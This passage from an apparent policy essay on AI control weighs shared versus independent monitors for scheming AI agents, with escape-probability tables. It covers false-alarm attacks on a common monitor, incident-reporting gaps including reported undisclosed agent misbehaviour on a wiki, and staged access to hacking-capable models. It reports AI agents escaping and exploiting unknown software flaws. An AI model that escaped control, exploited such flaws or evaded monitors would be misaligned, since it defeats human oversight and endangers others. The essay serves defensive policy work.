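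The commenter prefers to give the work to the least suspicious model and have different models monitor it. The essay also suggests this arrangement. A scheming monitor can fail to report something, but it is poorly placed to do much harm itself. With the essay's numbers, the chance that the trusted model and a monitor of one other type both scheme is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 21%. If an honest monitor could always stop a scheming worker, the company would get most of the benefit of the best mixture without the danger in the last row of the table.

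The monitor could even come from a competitor, with OpenAI's models checking Anthropic's, for example, and vice versa. Each company would have to show a rival some of its most sensitive work, so the essay suggests using secure servers run by a third party. The companies' models may also differ in ability, so a weaker one could miss what a stronger one does. Creating variants of a single model is cheaper because they can share the expensive early stage of training, but they would also share any weaknesses acquired at that stage.

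### One common standard

The simplest policy would be for every developer to run the same monitor. Experts could concentrate on improving it, small developers would get the same protection as large ones, and auditors could compare companies directly, but a mistake in the monitor would affect everyone.

Suppose AI models at ten developers all try to escape using the same method. A well-funded common monitor has a 5% chance of missing it. If the developers instead build ten separate monitors with smaller teams, each monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing it. Each developer could also run the common monitor alongside its own.

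| Arrangement | At least one AI escapes | All ten escape |
|---|---|---|
| One common monitor | 5% | 5% |
| Ten separate monitors | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Common monitor plus a separate one at each developer | 3.3% | 1 in 200 billion |

If a single escape would be a catastrophe, one good shared monitor is far better than ten separate ones. Adding a local monitor to the shared one works better than either approach alone on both measures. The advantage would be smaller if the monitors made similar mistakes, which seems likely if they all run on language models.

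A common monitor that stops agents automatically is also somewhat less protected against over-stimulation, in which an attacker deliberately sets off false alarms. OpenAI warns its customers that a flag doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong. If every developer's agents depended on one monitor, someone who learned how to trigger it with harmless text might be able to halt agents at hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time.

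A standard could, however, leave the choice of monitor to developers and still require them to monitor every powerful agent, including those in internal tests, to keep the records where agents can't change them, and to decide in advance who can stop a test. A rogue AI would learn almost nothing useful from reading such requirements. They also address what went wrong in July better than a shared detector would, because OpenAI already had capable monitors but hadn't been running them on those tests. It now requires them for training and tests in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools.

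### Common reporting with varied detectors

Developers could instead keep their own detectors and share reports of what they catch. They would then all learn about new escape methods, while an AI that had learned how one company's monitor works would know less about the others. Each developer would have to use the reports to update its own system, so protection would arrive more slowly than with a common monitor, and small companies might not have the staff to do this. A detailed report could also show other AI systems what to try, especially if it ended up in their training data.

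The bigger problem is getting companies to report incidents. In September 2026, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Less than two weeks later, the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

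This is an improvement, but the company still decides what counts as an incident and how much to reveal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* similarly points out that the companies control what outside experts can see when they investigate dangerous behavior. Common reporting gives up some speed and consistency for variety, and without a duty to report, companies may not share much.

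### Tools for trusted defenders first

Differential access, a policy researchers proposed in 2025, would give defenders a head start with powerful AI tools for cybersecurity. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, check the identity of people who want riskier ones, and keep the most dangerous for a few vetted defenders. The policy would prioritize organizations that can handle the tools safely and whose work protects many others, such as makers of widely used software. In the strictest case, a government might keep the tool to itself and use it to test other organizations' defenses for them.

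Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so that they could secure their software. On June 9 it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organizations therefore had about two months to find and fix flaws before the wider release.

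This kind of head start could help against a rogue AI. The July agents relied partly on previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and defenders with a comparable model might have found some of them first. Developers could also give trusted defenders unpublished detection methods. As with Microsoft's early-warning program, a larger group would be more likely to leak them.

The policy also makes most organizations wait for the tools. Small businesses and hospitals may be among the last to get them, though they would benefit from fixes to the software they use. Someone has to decide who is trustworthy, and if the developer decides, its competitors and foreign organizations may not accept the choice.

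Identity checks were designed to stop human attackers. A criminal can't use a tool the developer refuses to provide, but a rogue AI already has its own abilities and doesn't need an account. It could be the model the developer is distributing, in which case differential access would put it inside the most important defenders' systems first. Defenders could reduce that danger by having another company's model check its work and by testing its patches before installing them.
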